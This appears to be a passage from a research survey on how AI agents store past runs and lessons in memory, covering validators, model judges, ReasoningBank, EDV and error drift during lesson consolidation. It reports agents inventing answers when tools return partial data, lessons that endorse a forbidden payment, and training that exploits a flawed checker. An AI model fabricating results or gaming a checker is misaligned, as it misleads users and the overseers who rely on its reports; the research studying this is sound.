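Similar outputs don't prove copying, however, because a model that gets two similar questions would probably write similar code for both even without memory. A comparison with error-free memory gives stronger evidence. For every AgentDriver task, Xiong and colleagues retrieved the same records as before but replaced the agent's stored path with the true one, so only the correctness of the examples changed.

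Under every rule for adding records, AgentDriver did worse from the start with its own paths than with corrected ones. The gap widened over time when the agent stored everything or relied on the model judge. Under the strict rule it shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths. With corrected paths, the agent did about equally well whether it stored everything or only what the judge selected, so the harm came from what the records contained, not from which tasks they covered. In another test, Xiong and colleagues added random noise to AgentDriver's starting records and let it store nothing new. Performance fell quickly within 500 tasks, so errors in memory do harm even when the agent can't copy them into new records.

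### Using later results to find bad records

A validator usually checks a run once, before it is reused. Xiong and colleagues also tested a rule that deletes records after reuse if the tasks that used them went badly. Each time the agent retrieves a record, the system logs how well the new task went. If the agent has retrieved the record more than n times and the average result is at or below a threshold β, the system deletes it. For EHRAgent, n was 5, and β was 0.7 with ground truth and 0.3 with the model's own signal. For AgentDriver, the system deleted a record after at least five uses if the resulting paths were on average more than 5.0 from the true ones.

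The same validator decided what to store and how well later tasks had gone. This made a large difference:

| Validator | Deletion by later usefulness | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No | 31.35% | 37.04% | 60.67% |
| Model | Yes | 32.04% | 34.02% | 53.08% |
| Ground truth | No | 38.89% | 50.94% | 63.33% |
| Ground truth | Yes | 42.65% | 51.81% | 67.67% |

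When runs were checked against ground truth, deleting some of them from memory still improved all three agents, even though every stored run had matched the correct answer. Some correct runs were evidently bad examples. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, Xiong and colleagues call these "seemingly correct executions" that can mislead the agent when reused, and say that later results provide quality labels without extra labelling.

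It is less clear how many of the deleted records contained a subtle flaw. Xiong and colleagues found that the agent's new code resembled the deleted records less than the surviving ones, even when the tasks were equally similar. A record that the agent does not follow may be flawed, or it may be sound but not fit the new task. EHRAgent was right about 43% of the time, so a deletion threshold of 0.7 can also remove a sound record just because most of the questions that retrieve it are difficult.

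The refund agent's stored run from the first section counted 30 days from purchase instead of delivery and still paid the right amount. Suppose the agent makes no other mistakes and retrieves this run for ten later customers. If late deliveries cause it to refuse four refunds that the shop owes, the average result is 0.6, and the system deletes the record. If only one delivery is late, the average is 0.9, and the record stays. In the long run, a system with a threshold of 0.7 keeps any record whose mistake causes failures in fewer than 30% of its uses, and many misapplied domain rules fail only in unusual cases. The system also keeps records that the agent rarely retrieves, whatever they contain.

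The rule also depends on accurate verdicts on later tasks. If the refund agent's judge counts the period from purchase, it approves each wrongful refusal, and the faulty record earns a perfect average. A judge that rejects good work causes sound records to be removed. Xiong and colleagues give this as a reason for the losses in the table, the largest of which was 7.6 points for CIC-IoT Agent.

When ground truth is available, a smaller memory bank can do better than a larger one. Xiong and colleagues combined two deletion rules, one based on how useful records were and one that removed rarely retrieved records. With both rules, EHRAgent scored 42.88% with 248 records, compared with 38.89% with 1,012. A specialist could realistically read 248 records and look for flaws that neither rule detects.

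### Where storing successful runs works well

Memory banks of past runs have brought steady gains in other experiments. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian also used GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025). Their agent began with a few human-written examples, attempted a set of training tasks and stored its successful runs. They then tested it on tasks that had not been used to build the memory.

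ALFWorld is a simulated household in which the agent carries out text commands such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. InterCode-SQL requires the agent to write database queries, and Wordcraft is a game about combining elements to make new ones.

| Examples available | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Plus all successful runs | 89% | 79% | 64% |
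| Plus the most useful successful run per task | 90% | 81% | 72% |

Sarukkai and colleagues' results fit those of Xiong and colleagues better than they first seem to. Sarukkai and colleagues kept a run only if the environment reported success, which corresponds to the strict rule that helped all three of Xiong and colleagues' agents. Their comparison did not include a bank of all runs or one selected by a model judge. Their choice of tasks also reflects this reliance on the environment's report of success. They left out question-answering benchmarks, partly because performance there depends on how well a model evaluates itself, and WebShop, a shopping benchmark, after finding bugs and incorrect rewards.

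The success signal in ALFWorld is unusually reliable because the simulator tracks every object, so it can check whether the agent heated the potato and where the potato is now. An agent gets no credit for reporting that it has finished when it hasn't. A hospital database has no such signal for a new question, since someone would already have to know the answer. InterCode-SQL is the closest of the three to EHRAgent's work, and its environment compares the query's result with a reference answer.

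Other features of ALFWorld probably make its flawed runs less harmful. It has six types of task, so a new task usually resembles many stored ones. The agent also receives a reply after every action and can recover if an example leads it to the wrong cupboard, whereas AgentDriver commits to a whole path at once. Neither study separated these effects from the quality of the success signal.

Later work supports the view that ALFWorld is a forgiving test of memory. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini agents with different rules for discarding entries from a limited memory. Having a memory helped, but the rules performed too similarly to tell apart over 100 to 200 ordinary ALFWorld tasks. Too few bad records built up to cause trouble, so Reddy ran a further test in which 75% of the entries were artificial distractors.

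Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested three newer models on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of simulated science experiments. A memory of past runs improved on a plain agent in all nine combinations of model and task. On ALFWorld, Gemma-4-31B rose from 72.7% to 96.0% and Llama-4-Scout from 29.3% to 41.6%. This memory stored each run with its outcome, whereas an agent using a bank that keeps everything without reliable labels can't tell failed examples from good ones. The paper is mainly about errors that reappear when a model writes new rules from old runs, rather than the direct copying described here.

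A reliable success signal still does not guarantee a good example. Sarukkai and colleagues found that some successful runs led to failures when the agent retrieved them, because those runs had succeeded despite bad decisions. To find them, they gave each run τ a usefulness score:

Q(τ) = Σ oᵢ·fᵢ(τ) / Σ fᵢ(τ)

The sums cover all tasks i for which the agent retrieved the run. Here oᵢ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ(τ) is how many times the agent retrieved the run during that task. Runs retrieved for fewer than three tasks received an average score because there was too little evidence to judge them.

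Sarukkai and colleagues built five banks in parallel, so they often had several successful runs of the same task. They compared a memory made from the highest-scoring run for each task with one made from the lowest-scoring run. Every run in both had passed the success check. The high-scoring memory did better at all sizes on ALFWorld and Wordcraft, and at smaller sizes on InterCode-SQL. This is fairly direct evidence that the success check misses real differences in quality between correct runs. Choosing among runs of the same task also reduces the risk of confusing bad records with hard tasks, which is a problem with a fixed threshold. But it requires several attempts at each task, and it still depends on a trustworthy verdict for every later task.

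### Planting errors on purpose

The experiments so far compare whole memory banks, so they can't show the effect of a single flawed record. Researchers can measure that effect by planting a known error and tracking it. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) did this in *MemDoctor* with an assistant that answers questions about earlier conversations containing text and images. They changed the stored record of a fact, let the memory update as normal, and then asked about the fact. In a control run, they only reordered the sentences in the same records, which separated the effect of the error from the randomness of rerunning the system.

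When the record gave a plausible wrong value, the assistant answered wrongly 45% of the time, compared with 2% in the control run. Removing the fact caused less harm, with an increase of 25 points rather than 43. In 97% of the wrong answers that followed a planted value, the assistant quoted the altered record as its evidence, so a reader who checked only whether the answer had a source would have accepted them.

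The wrong value raised failures by 68 points when no other record or image supported the right answer, but by 10 points when one did. This supports the idea that an agent with several independent examples can withstand a bad one. Copying the error into neighbouring records removes this protection.

Jiang and colleagues also had the model that built the memory look for its own errors. When it wasn't told that its answer was wrong, it found no problem in two thirds of the cases with a planted value. Even when told and given up to five rounds to investigate, it named the correct source of the error in only 57% of these cases. They point out that a check against the memory will pass if every record and earlier version contains the same wrong value, and that detecting such errors probably requires an outside signal.

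These figures measure how much harm memory errors do, not how often they occur. Jiang and colleagues chose questions that the assistant had answered correctly and kept only edits that removed or changed the relevant fact, so a random error in a large memory would usually do less harm. The records also hold facts from conversations, so the figures do not apply directly to stored code or driving paths.

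An error can also stay in memory after it has stopped showing up in the answers. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted one error in the third turn of 15-turn conversations and tracked it with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B. With Qwen, the error raised the share of answers containing it by 58 percentage points in the next turn but only 4 points twelve turns later. The error stayed in memory longer, especially when the system stored each exchange as a separate entry, as the memory banks in this section do. It gradually disappeared when the system regularly rewrote its whole memory.

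Xiao and colleagues then tried to correct the error a few turns after planting it, using Qwen and the system that rewrites its memory. Correcting only the conversation removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, correcting only the memory removed 70.2%, and correcting both removed 98.3%. An operator who deletes a bad record while the agent is still working therefore also has to deal with the text the agent has already written under that record's influence.

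## ReasoningBank and EDV: judging runs and reviewing lessons

In Xiong and colleagues' driving experiment, an agent did worse when a model judge chose which records to add to its memory than when nothing was added. ReasoningBank and EDV also work without an answer key, but they store lessons instead of whole runs. A model must first judge how a run went and then decide what to learn from it, and it can make a mistake at either step. ReasoningBank uses one model for both steps, while EDV divides the work among three models and stores a lesson only if two of them approve it.

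### One model in every role

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests its system mainly on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. The memory bank starts empty, and the tasks arrive one at a time.

After each task, the model that did the work also judges it. It reads the request, the agent's actions, the final state of the web page and the reply to the user, and answers "success" or "failure". It then writes up to three lessons, in which it is prompted to explain why the run worked or, if it failed, what went wrong and how to prevent it. The system adds the lessons to the bank without checking them further. For each new task, it finds the most similar earlier task and puts that task's lessons into the agent's prompt.

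The verdict determines whether a run becomes advice to follow or a warning, but it doesn't remove any runs. If the judge accepts a failed run, that run becomes a recommended strategy.

One of the paper's examples shows how this could happen. A user asked for the date of their first purchase. Without memory, the agent looked only at the table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. With a lesson from earlier tasks, it went through the full order history and found the right date. The run without memory produced no error message and gave a real order's date. A judge that also mistook the recent orders for the complete list would accept that answer, and the model would then explain why reading that table works.

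On average, the lessons helped. Compared with running without memory, they raised the success rate on WebArena from 40.5% to 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Adding lessons from failed runs to those from successful runs raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%. But the score fell from 49.7% with lessons from one earlier task to 44.4% with lessons from four, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to conflicts or noise.

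Researchers still use this design with stronger models. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) includes a version of ReasoningBank in a larger memory system, run with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and other models. Each model did the tasks, judged its own runs and wrote the lessons.

### A judge that is right 72.7% of the time

Ouyang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and compared its verdicts with WebArena's own evaluation on the 187 shopping tasks. The judge was right on 136 tasks (72.7%) and wrong on 51. With ReasoningBank, the agent solved about half of these tasks, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have been right about half the time.

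To find out how much such mistakes matter, they replaced the judge with a simulated one that flipped the correct verdict for each run with a fixed probability, such as 10% to simulate 90% accuracy. The lowest accuracy they tested was 50%, equivalent to a coin toss. The agent did best when every verdict was correct, but its success rate barely changed between 70% and 90% accuracy. In *ReasoningBank*, Google's blog post about the work, Yan and Lee (2026) call the system "quite robust against judgment noise".

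The experiment is evidence only that ReasoningBank tolerates random mislabelling on one set of tasks with one model, but a real judge's mistakes depend on what happened in the run.

Random flips mislabel successes and failures at the same rate. If half the runs succeed and the judge is right 72.7% of the time, random errors would mean that about 27% of the runs labelled as successes had failed. In a separate test of ReasoningBank on the shopping tasks, *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) found that 52.9% of the lessons labelled as coming from successes came from failed runs with a Gemini model, and 59.5% with a GPT model. A lower success rate could explain part of the difference, but even if only 30% of the runs had succeeded, random errors at 72.7% accuracy would give about 47%. These judges were therefore less accurate than that, more inclined to accept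 runs than to reject them, or both.

The agents used these lessons, mentioning them 8 to 12 times per task on average. When a lesson was too general or didn't quite fit, an agent sometimes followed the lesson instead of the current page, and took extra steps or stopped too early.

Errors that the judge shares with the agent are also concentrated on one kind of task, rather than spread across tasks like random errors. Suppose the refund agent from the first section handles 100 returns and wrongly refuses 20 customers whose parcels came late, because it counts the 30 days from purchase. A judge that errs at random 30% of the time labels about six of these refusals as successes and 14 as failures. The bank then contains some bad advice about late parcels, but also many lessons that could lead the agent to reconsider its rule. A judge that shares the agent's misunderstanding accepts all 20 refusals.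 If it is right about the other 80 returns, its accuracy is 80%, higher than the random judge's 70%, yet every lesson about late parcels contains the wrong rule.

A randomly flipped verdict may also be easier to recover from than a misunderstanding shared by the judge and the agent. If a run ended in an error message but was labeled a success, the model that has to explain the success may notice the contradiction. With a shared misunderstanding, there is no contradiction to notice, because the transcript, the verdict and the lesson are all consistent. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this.

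Experiments on reinforcement learning with a checker offer more direct evidence. In this kind of training, a model produces answers and becomes more likely to repeat those the checker accepts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that Plesner and colleagues flipped a checker's verdicts at random and saw little damage up to an error rate of 15%. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) instead tested a checker that wrongly accepted any answer that triggered a particular rule. One such rule was triggered by the word "python". When it always applied, training collapsed. When it applied 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the model no longer exploited the error, and training was close to normal. The same mistake did less harm when it was less predictable.

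Some systematic errors do less damage. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of such experiments, concludes that errors a model can't turn into a reward behave much like random noise. Wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes still lowered accuracy, by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These figures don't carry over to ReasoningBank, because a memory bank pushes an agent towards the judge's blind spots less strongly than training does. But they show that a checker's accuracy alone is a poor guide to the harm its errors cause.

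### The Self-Confirmation Trap

A perfect judge would not guarantee that ReasoningBank's lessons are correct. Ouyang and colleagues' simulation changed only the verdicts, and the agent's own model still wrote the lessons. Even when the verdict correctly marks a run as failed, the model can write a lesson that attributes the failure to the wrong step.

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that changes flight reservations. The task's rules forbid paying for a change with a travel certificate, but the agent tries to, and the system rejects the payment. The agent decides that it performed the steps in the wrong order and stores a lesson to reorder them and try again. Any reasonable judge would label the run a failure, but the lesson still recommends the forbidden payment.

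Zhu and colleagues call it the Self-Confirmation Trap when an agent makes a mistake during a run and the stored lesson then endorses or excuses it. A reviewer counts a lesson as a trap only if the task's rules or the system's feedback show that the action was wrong and the lesson recommends or justifies that action. An accurate note that the certificate was refused does not count, and neither does an error that first appears when a model writes the lesson.

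The paper's first version, *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* (2026), described a narrower case, in which a wrong but self-consistent run is mistaken for a success. The current definition also covers failed runs, as in the certificate example.

### EDV's three stages

EDV (Execute, Distill, Verify) uses three models: MiniMax-M2.1, Mimo-V2-Flash and GLM-4.7. For each task, two of them execute it and the third writes the lessons.

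In the first stage, each of the two executors runs the task twice from the start without seeing the other's work, which gives four trajectories. If one model tries the certificate and the other pays with a gift card, the trajectories show the difference.

In the second stage, the third model compares the four trajectories with the task's rules and the tools' feedback. It picks the best one, prioritizing compliance with the rules first, then accuracy, then efficiency. It must pick one even if all four failed. It then proposes one to three lessons and is supposed to state when each applies.

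In the third stage, the two executors review the proposed lessons separately. Each sees the task, the rules, the tools and all four trajectories, but no answer key. Their instructions are to reject by default, and to turn down advice that is unsupported, vague, obvious or already in the rules. The system stores a lesson only if both approve it. After this construction phase, the bank stays fixed, and a single agent uses it to solve tasks.

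The reviewers can check a lesson against the trajectories and the rules. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how much access to such evidence can matter. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the original, correct runs equally often, so it wasn't detecting the faults. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault of these types and flagged none of 100 correct runs. A simulated desk with exact rules makes such a check easy, and real transcripts leave more room for interpretation.

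### How many wrong lessons get through

Zhu and colleagues compared the lessons that four methods stored for the same retail tasks. Three people judged each lesson without knowing which method had produced it. They read it alongside its source trajectories and the rules, decided by majority whether it was a trap, and rated its correctness from 1 to 5.

| Method | How it makes lessons | Traps among stored lessons | Correctness |
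|---|---|---|---|
| Direct self-reflection | The agent writes lessons from its own single run | 22% | 3.5 |
| ReasoningBank | The model judges its run, then writes lessons | 16% | 3.8 |
| ReasoningBank, multi-run variant | One model compares four of its own runs | 11% | 4.0 |
| EDV | Two models run the task, a third writes, both executors review | 5% | 4.5 |

The paper doesn't give the number of lessons behind each percentage. A method with a lower rate could still have stored more traps in total if it wrote more lessons, and without the counts nobody can calculate how much of the difference is due to chance.

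The comparison also covers only tasks that at least one run failed. This makes sense for finding traps like the travel certificate, but it leaves out tasks on which every run reached the right result by a wrong rule. For example, the figures would exclude the refund agent's first case if the other runs also succeeded.

A second test isolates the review stage. Zhu and colleagues had people label each lesson in a pool of proposed lessons as correct or incorrect, and applied different selection rules to that same pool. The table converts their percentages into lessons per 1,000 proposed.

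| Rule | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons kept | Retained precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 800 | 200 | 80.0% |
| Keep 680 at random | 544 | 136 | 80.0% |
| Reviewer A approves | 720 | 80 | 90.0% |
| Reviewer B approves | 704 | 64 | 91.7% |
| Both approve (EDV) | 656 | 24 | 96.5% |

The two reviewers together rejected 88% of the wrong lessons and lost 18% of the correct ones. These figures fit the filtering formula from the first section. The labels don't separate overt failures from subtle flaws, so the two merge into one group with a share of 20% and a false acceptance rate of 12%:

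retained precision = 0.80 × 0.82 / (0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.12) = 0.656 / 0.680 ≈ 96.5%

Adding reviewer B to reviewer A removes another 56 wrong lessons per 1,000, but also 64 correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong lesson does compared with the good a correct one does. Some of the correct lessons removed probably had little value, since the reviewers are prompted to reject correct advice if it is obvious or repeats the rules.

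The reviewers' mistakes overlapped surprisingly little. Reviewer A passed 40% of the wrong lessons and reviewer B passed 32%. 12% of the wrong lessons got past both, close to the 12.8% expected if their mistakes were independent. By contrast, Hossain and colleagues found strongly correlated errors in leading models from different companies. One possible reason for the difference is that EDV's reviewers could look up the answer in the rules and transcripts, whereas judges that rely on their training tend to have learned the same things.

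The pool may also have been too small to reveal a correlation. Zhu and colleagues don't report its size, but the smallest pool consistent with all of these percentages has 125 lessons, 25 of them wrong. At that size, an 88% rejection rate is 22 out of 25, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 97%, or in a narrower range if the pool was larger.

The trap rate and the filter test results also can't come from the same set of lessons. Every trap is a wrong lesson, but 5% of the lessons in EDV's bank were traps in the first test, and only 3.5% of the lessons that passed the filter in the second test were wrong. This may be because the first test used only tasks with a failed run, which are more likely to produce bad advice.

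### Removing and correcting a bad lesson

To measure the harm, Zhu and colleagues chose retail tasks that were not used to build the memory and for which the agent's normal search returned a confirmed trap. They ran these tasks with the trap in place, with the trap removed, and with its false claim corrected, keeping the other retrieved lessons the same. People who didn't know which version the agent had seen then checked whether it repeated the specific mistake.

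| Lesson | Runs | Mistake repeated | Task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 60 | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 60 | 20% | 65% |

Removing the lesson prevented the mistake in a fifth of the runs. The agent still made it in 30%, presumably because a trap records a mistake that models tend to make on their own. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, by contrast, the assistant almost never gave a wrong answer unless someone had altered its memory. A filter that rejects a bad lesson therefore only returns the agent to its usual error rate, while a corrected lesson lowers that rate further.

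The 60 runs per version include repeats of the same tasks, and the paper doesn't report how many different tasks there were. The cases were also chosen because the agent retrieved a trap, so the figures measure the effect of a trap when an agent sees it, not how much traps lower performance overall.

Overall performance changed much less. On the retail part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks with strict rules, the agent solved 82.2% of tasks without memory, 87.1% with EDV's unreviewed lessons and 88.6% with the reviewed ones. The review added 1.5 points to the 4.9 gained from unreviewed lessons, and increased the tokens used to build the memory by about 6%. When Zhu and colleagues added a similar two-model review to ReasoningBank's multi-run variant, the score rose by only 0.4 points, from 86.0% to 86.4%.

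These scores come from tasks that EDV had already used to build its memory. On new tasks of the same kinds, the agent solved an average of 76.4% without memory, 81.1% with the multi-run variant and 85.1% with EDV across airline, retail and telecom. The lessons therefore carry over to new tasks, but Zhu and colleagues examined lesson quality and the effect of traps only in retail.

### Mistakes that every transcript supports

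EDV's reviewers read what happened in the four runs but don't run the task again with the new lesson, so they can't discover that the lesson fails under conditions that didn't occur in those runs. Each reviewer also took part in two of the runs, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an executor may bring its original misconception to the review.

A successful tool call also doesn't prove that an action was allowed. If the reservation system accepted the travel certificate despite the rule against it, all four runs could end with a paid reservation and no error. The reviewers could still catch the mistake, because they have the text of the rule, but nothing in the transcripts would prompt them to look for it. The prompt also puts the rules and previously stored lessons in the same field, so a bad lesson from an earlier task could appear next to the rules and influence the review.

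Sometimes the transcript itself contains false information. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) disturbed the tools of four agents, for example by blocking a file, locking a database or returning only part of the data. Across 2,100 such runs, 6% to 26% ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact, depending on the model. When a tool returned incomplete data that looked normal, the rate of such answers averaged 38%. When a tool refused access to a file, most agents reported that they couldn't get the data.

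In one case the correct total revenue was $48,750, but the agent received only half of the rows, added them up and reported $32,000. The addition was correct, and every number came from a tool. A judge reading the transcript would see a sensible query, plausible data and an answer that matches the data. If the system stored the run as a success, a later agent could learn to accept the first result of such a query without counting the rows.

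Kaynar and colleagues tried to catch these answers with a second, stronger model and a set of automatic checks. Across all types of fault, this lowered the share of invented answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. With incomplete data, the share fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the automatic checks alone didn't lower it at all. Telling the agent never to invent data didn't help in these cases either, since an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. Running the task several times, as EDV does, would expose the problem if only one run received incomplete data, but not if the tool cut off the rows every time, because all four runs would then agree on the wrong total.

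### Judges that agree with each other

Many projects have no answer key and test their judge by comparing it with another judge. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a typical example, trains an agent to delegate parts of a task to other agents and to give each one access only to the files and tools it needs. GLM-5.2 invented the tasks, carried them out and judged the results in a separate session. It kept 2,871 of 4,413 runs as training examples. A second judge, GPT-6 Sol, reviewed a random sample of 100 runs and agreed with GLM-5.2's overall verdict on 91.

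In the other nine cases, one of the judges must have been wrong. In the 91 where they agreed, they may both have been right or both wrong, and the agreement rate doesn't show how often each happened. If 15 of the 100 runs had a flaw that both judges overlooked, they would still agree 91 times. If GLM-5.2 then kept 65 of the 100, the same share as over the whole set, at least 15 of those 65 would be flawed, and retained precision would be at most 77%.

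Other studies suggest this is a practical concern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), shared mistakes led judges to overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider or family. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), model judges predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of something on real users. The agreement between two judges, corrected for chance, was three to four times as strong as either judge's agreement with the real results.

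Larger panels help less than their size suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimate that ten open-weight judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes on questions about whether one sentence follows from or explains another.

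The filter in *From Procedures to Permissions* was still useful. An agent trained on the selected runs completed 56.6% of the tasks in a delegation benchmark, compared with 49.2% for one trained without the selection and 45.0% for the original model. The judge most often rejected runs for wrong or incomplete results, which it found in 895 cases. In one printed example, the agent couldn't log in to a service and submitted a report with empty lists.

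The judge's instructions cover the skill that the project set out to teach less thoroughly. They tell the judge to check whether the result is correct, whether the agent respected protected files, whether the run looks natural and whether the agent actually used the skill it was given, but not whether it granted another agent more access than necessary. The model that carried out the tasks worked from a plan that listed minimal permissions, but if it granted access to a whole folder when one file would have been enough, the run could still meet all four criteria. GPT-6 Sol applied the same criteria, so it could have agreed with GLM-5.2 on every such run.

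## Lessons that become wrong when experience is summarised

A lesson can be wrong even if every run it was drawn from was right. Agents that keep lessons usually revise them as new runs come in. A model reads the latest run alongside the existing lessons, then adds to, merges or rewords them. Researchers call this consolidation. Each revision can introduce a mistake, which a validator that checks only the runs won't catch.

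### Nineteen puzzles with correct solutions

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* with puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, where a solver sees pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to recolour the largest object or to erase everything outside a frame. The researchers generated the puzzles by combining six ways of choosing objects with seven things to do to them, so they knew the rule behind every puzzle.

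One experiment used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. GPT-5.4 went through them one at a time, ten times over, and updated its lessons after each puzzle. It saw a correct solution every time, so no faulty run could get into the memory. After the tenth round, with its lessons in the prompt, it solved only 10 of the 19 puzzles (52.6%). When it instead wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it solved 18.

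Zhang and colleagues write in the abstract that GPT-5.4 fails on 54% of these puzzles, but in the introduction they give the failure rate as 46%. The count of 10 out of 19 shows that the introduction is correct and that 54% is roughly the success rate.

The drop from 100% probably overstates the damage, because a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it on the next try. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times. On the 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 55.8% when it updated its lessons one puzzle at a time and 70.0% when it wrote them from the whole set. They also tested a larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 could solve without memory at least half the time:

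| Memory | Average success | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

If the 33 include the original 19, and GPT-5.4 could reliably solve those 19, the average without memory would be at least 79%. It was 58.5%, so some of those 19 successes were luck. The fall from 58.5% to 38.5% is the fairer measure, and it is several times larger than the variation between runs.

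In the row for one round, average success fell by only 3.4 points, but GPT-5.4 failed all ten runs on 11 of the 33 puzzles. It must therefore have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons made it more reliable on two thirds of the puzzles but stopped it from solving the rest. Chance can't explain the 11 unsolved puzzles, since a puzzle with a 50% success rate has only a 0.1% chance of going unsolved ten times in a row.

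### How a correct solution becomes a bad lesson

One cause is that the model merges tasks that don't belong together. In a run with 19 puzzles of all six types, GPT-5.4's memory held a single lesson after 190 updates. The lesson was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. Without memory, GPT-5.4 wrote a program that was right on all ten test grids, but with the lesson it wrote one that looked for a frame and failed on all ten.

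GPT-5.4 can tell the six task types apart after enough updates. When Zhang and colleagues let it keep whole examples and write lessons only when it chose to, it eventually stored examples of every type, after 71 updates and 568 examples. When it had to write lessons after every batch of eight examples, it often merged examples of different types. It also wrote better lessons when it worked on one type of task at a time than when it summarised a mixture.

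A lesson can also lose the condition that made it useful. Zhang and colleagues trace one lesson through several rewrites. The lesson is about puzzles with a large frame, where the solver has to keep only the objects inside the frame.

| Version | Change to the kept objects that the lesson describes |
|---|---|
| Earliest | Mirror each object from left to right |
| Middle | Recolour them all if the examples show this, otherwise leave them alone |
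| Last | Shift them all by the same distance if the examples show this, otherwise leave them alone |

The earliest version includes a formula for mirroring, which moves a cell in column *c* of an object *w* columns wide to column *w* − 1 − *c*. Suppose the frame contains an L-shape three columns wide, with its upright in column 0 and its foot pointing right. The formula moves the upright to column 2, so the foot points left, as the puzzle requires. An agent using the last version would remove the frame correctly, look for a common shift, find none and leave the L unchanged. Its answer would be wrong, even though the lesson originally included mirroring and no later puzzle had contradicted it.

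Zhang and colleagues print these versions but don't test them on such a puzzle, and an agent that studies the examples closely might notice the mirroring. Still, a reviewer would have trouble catching the loss. The last version contains no false statement and may fit the most recent puzzles perfectly, so a reviewer would need to still have the older ones to see what was missing.

Lessons can also lose their conditions more gradually. GPT-5-mini rewrote its memory 50 times while looking at a single puzzle, whose rule was to recolour the largest object. An early lesson mentioned "max size". By the fiftieth rewrite, this had become a "derived per-object numeric attribute", which could equally mean height, width or number of corners.

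The third cause is a lack of variety in the tasks. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave a model puzzles of one type, its lessons came to describe those particular puzzles. The model still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. These lessons would pass a check like the one described for Agent KB, which tries each lesson on its original task.

### Which part of the update does the damage

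Zhang and colleagues next had GPT-5.4 process 400 examples one at a time, restricting what it could access or change when it updated its lessons. They then tested it on new puzzles of the same six types.

| What GPT-5.4 could do at each update | Success on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| See and rewrite all its earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| See earlier lessons, but only add new ones | 50.0% |
| See earlier lessons, and add or delete but not rewrite | 64.0% |
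| Add lessons without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the correct solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% without any memory. Its score rose by 38 points when it kept 400 correct solutions as they were, and by about 5 points when it turned them into lessons.

Zhang and colleagues' figures don't really establish their claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Banning rewriting recovered only 6.8 of the 33.4 points lost, while hiding the earlier lessons as well recovered another 20. The effect of hiding them depended on the size of the updates. When examples came eight at a time, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with its earlier lessons hidden. Zhang and colleagues also report no error margins for the restricted versions. It is safer to conclude that several parts of the process do harm, and that some information is lost the first time a model summarises a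 solution, since even lessons written with the old ones hidden helped less than the solutions themselves.

An earlier summary can also override new evidence, as an example from another system shows. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites a summary of its progress after every action. The summary placed the agent in the bathroom and said a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The agent corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot, repeating it over several more updates despite seeing the empty pot each time. The claim eventually became vague and then disappeared without being corrected. Choi and colleagues selected this run afterwards, so it shows that such errors can persist but not how often they do.

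### Stronger agents and stored runs

More capable models might write better lessons. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them full control to inspect, revise and delete their own memory through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. The scores are for 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
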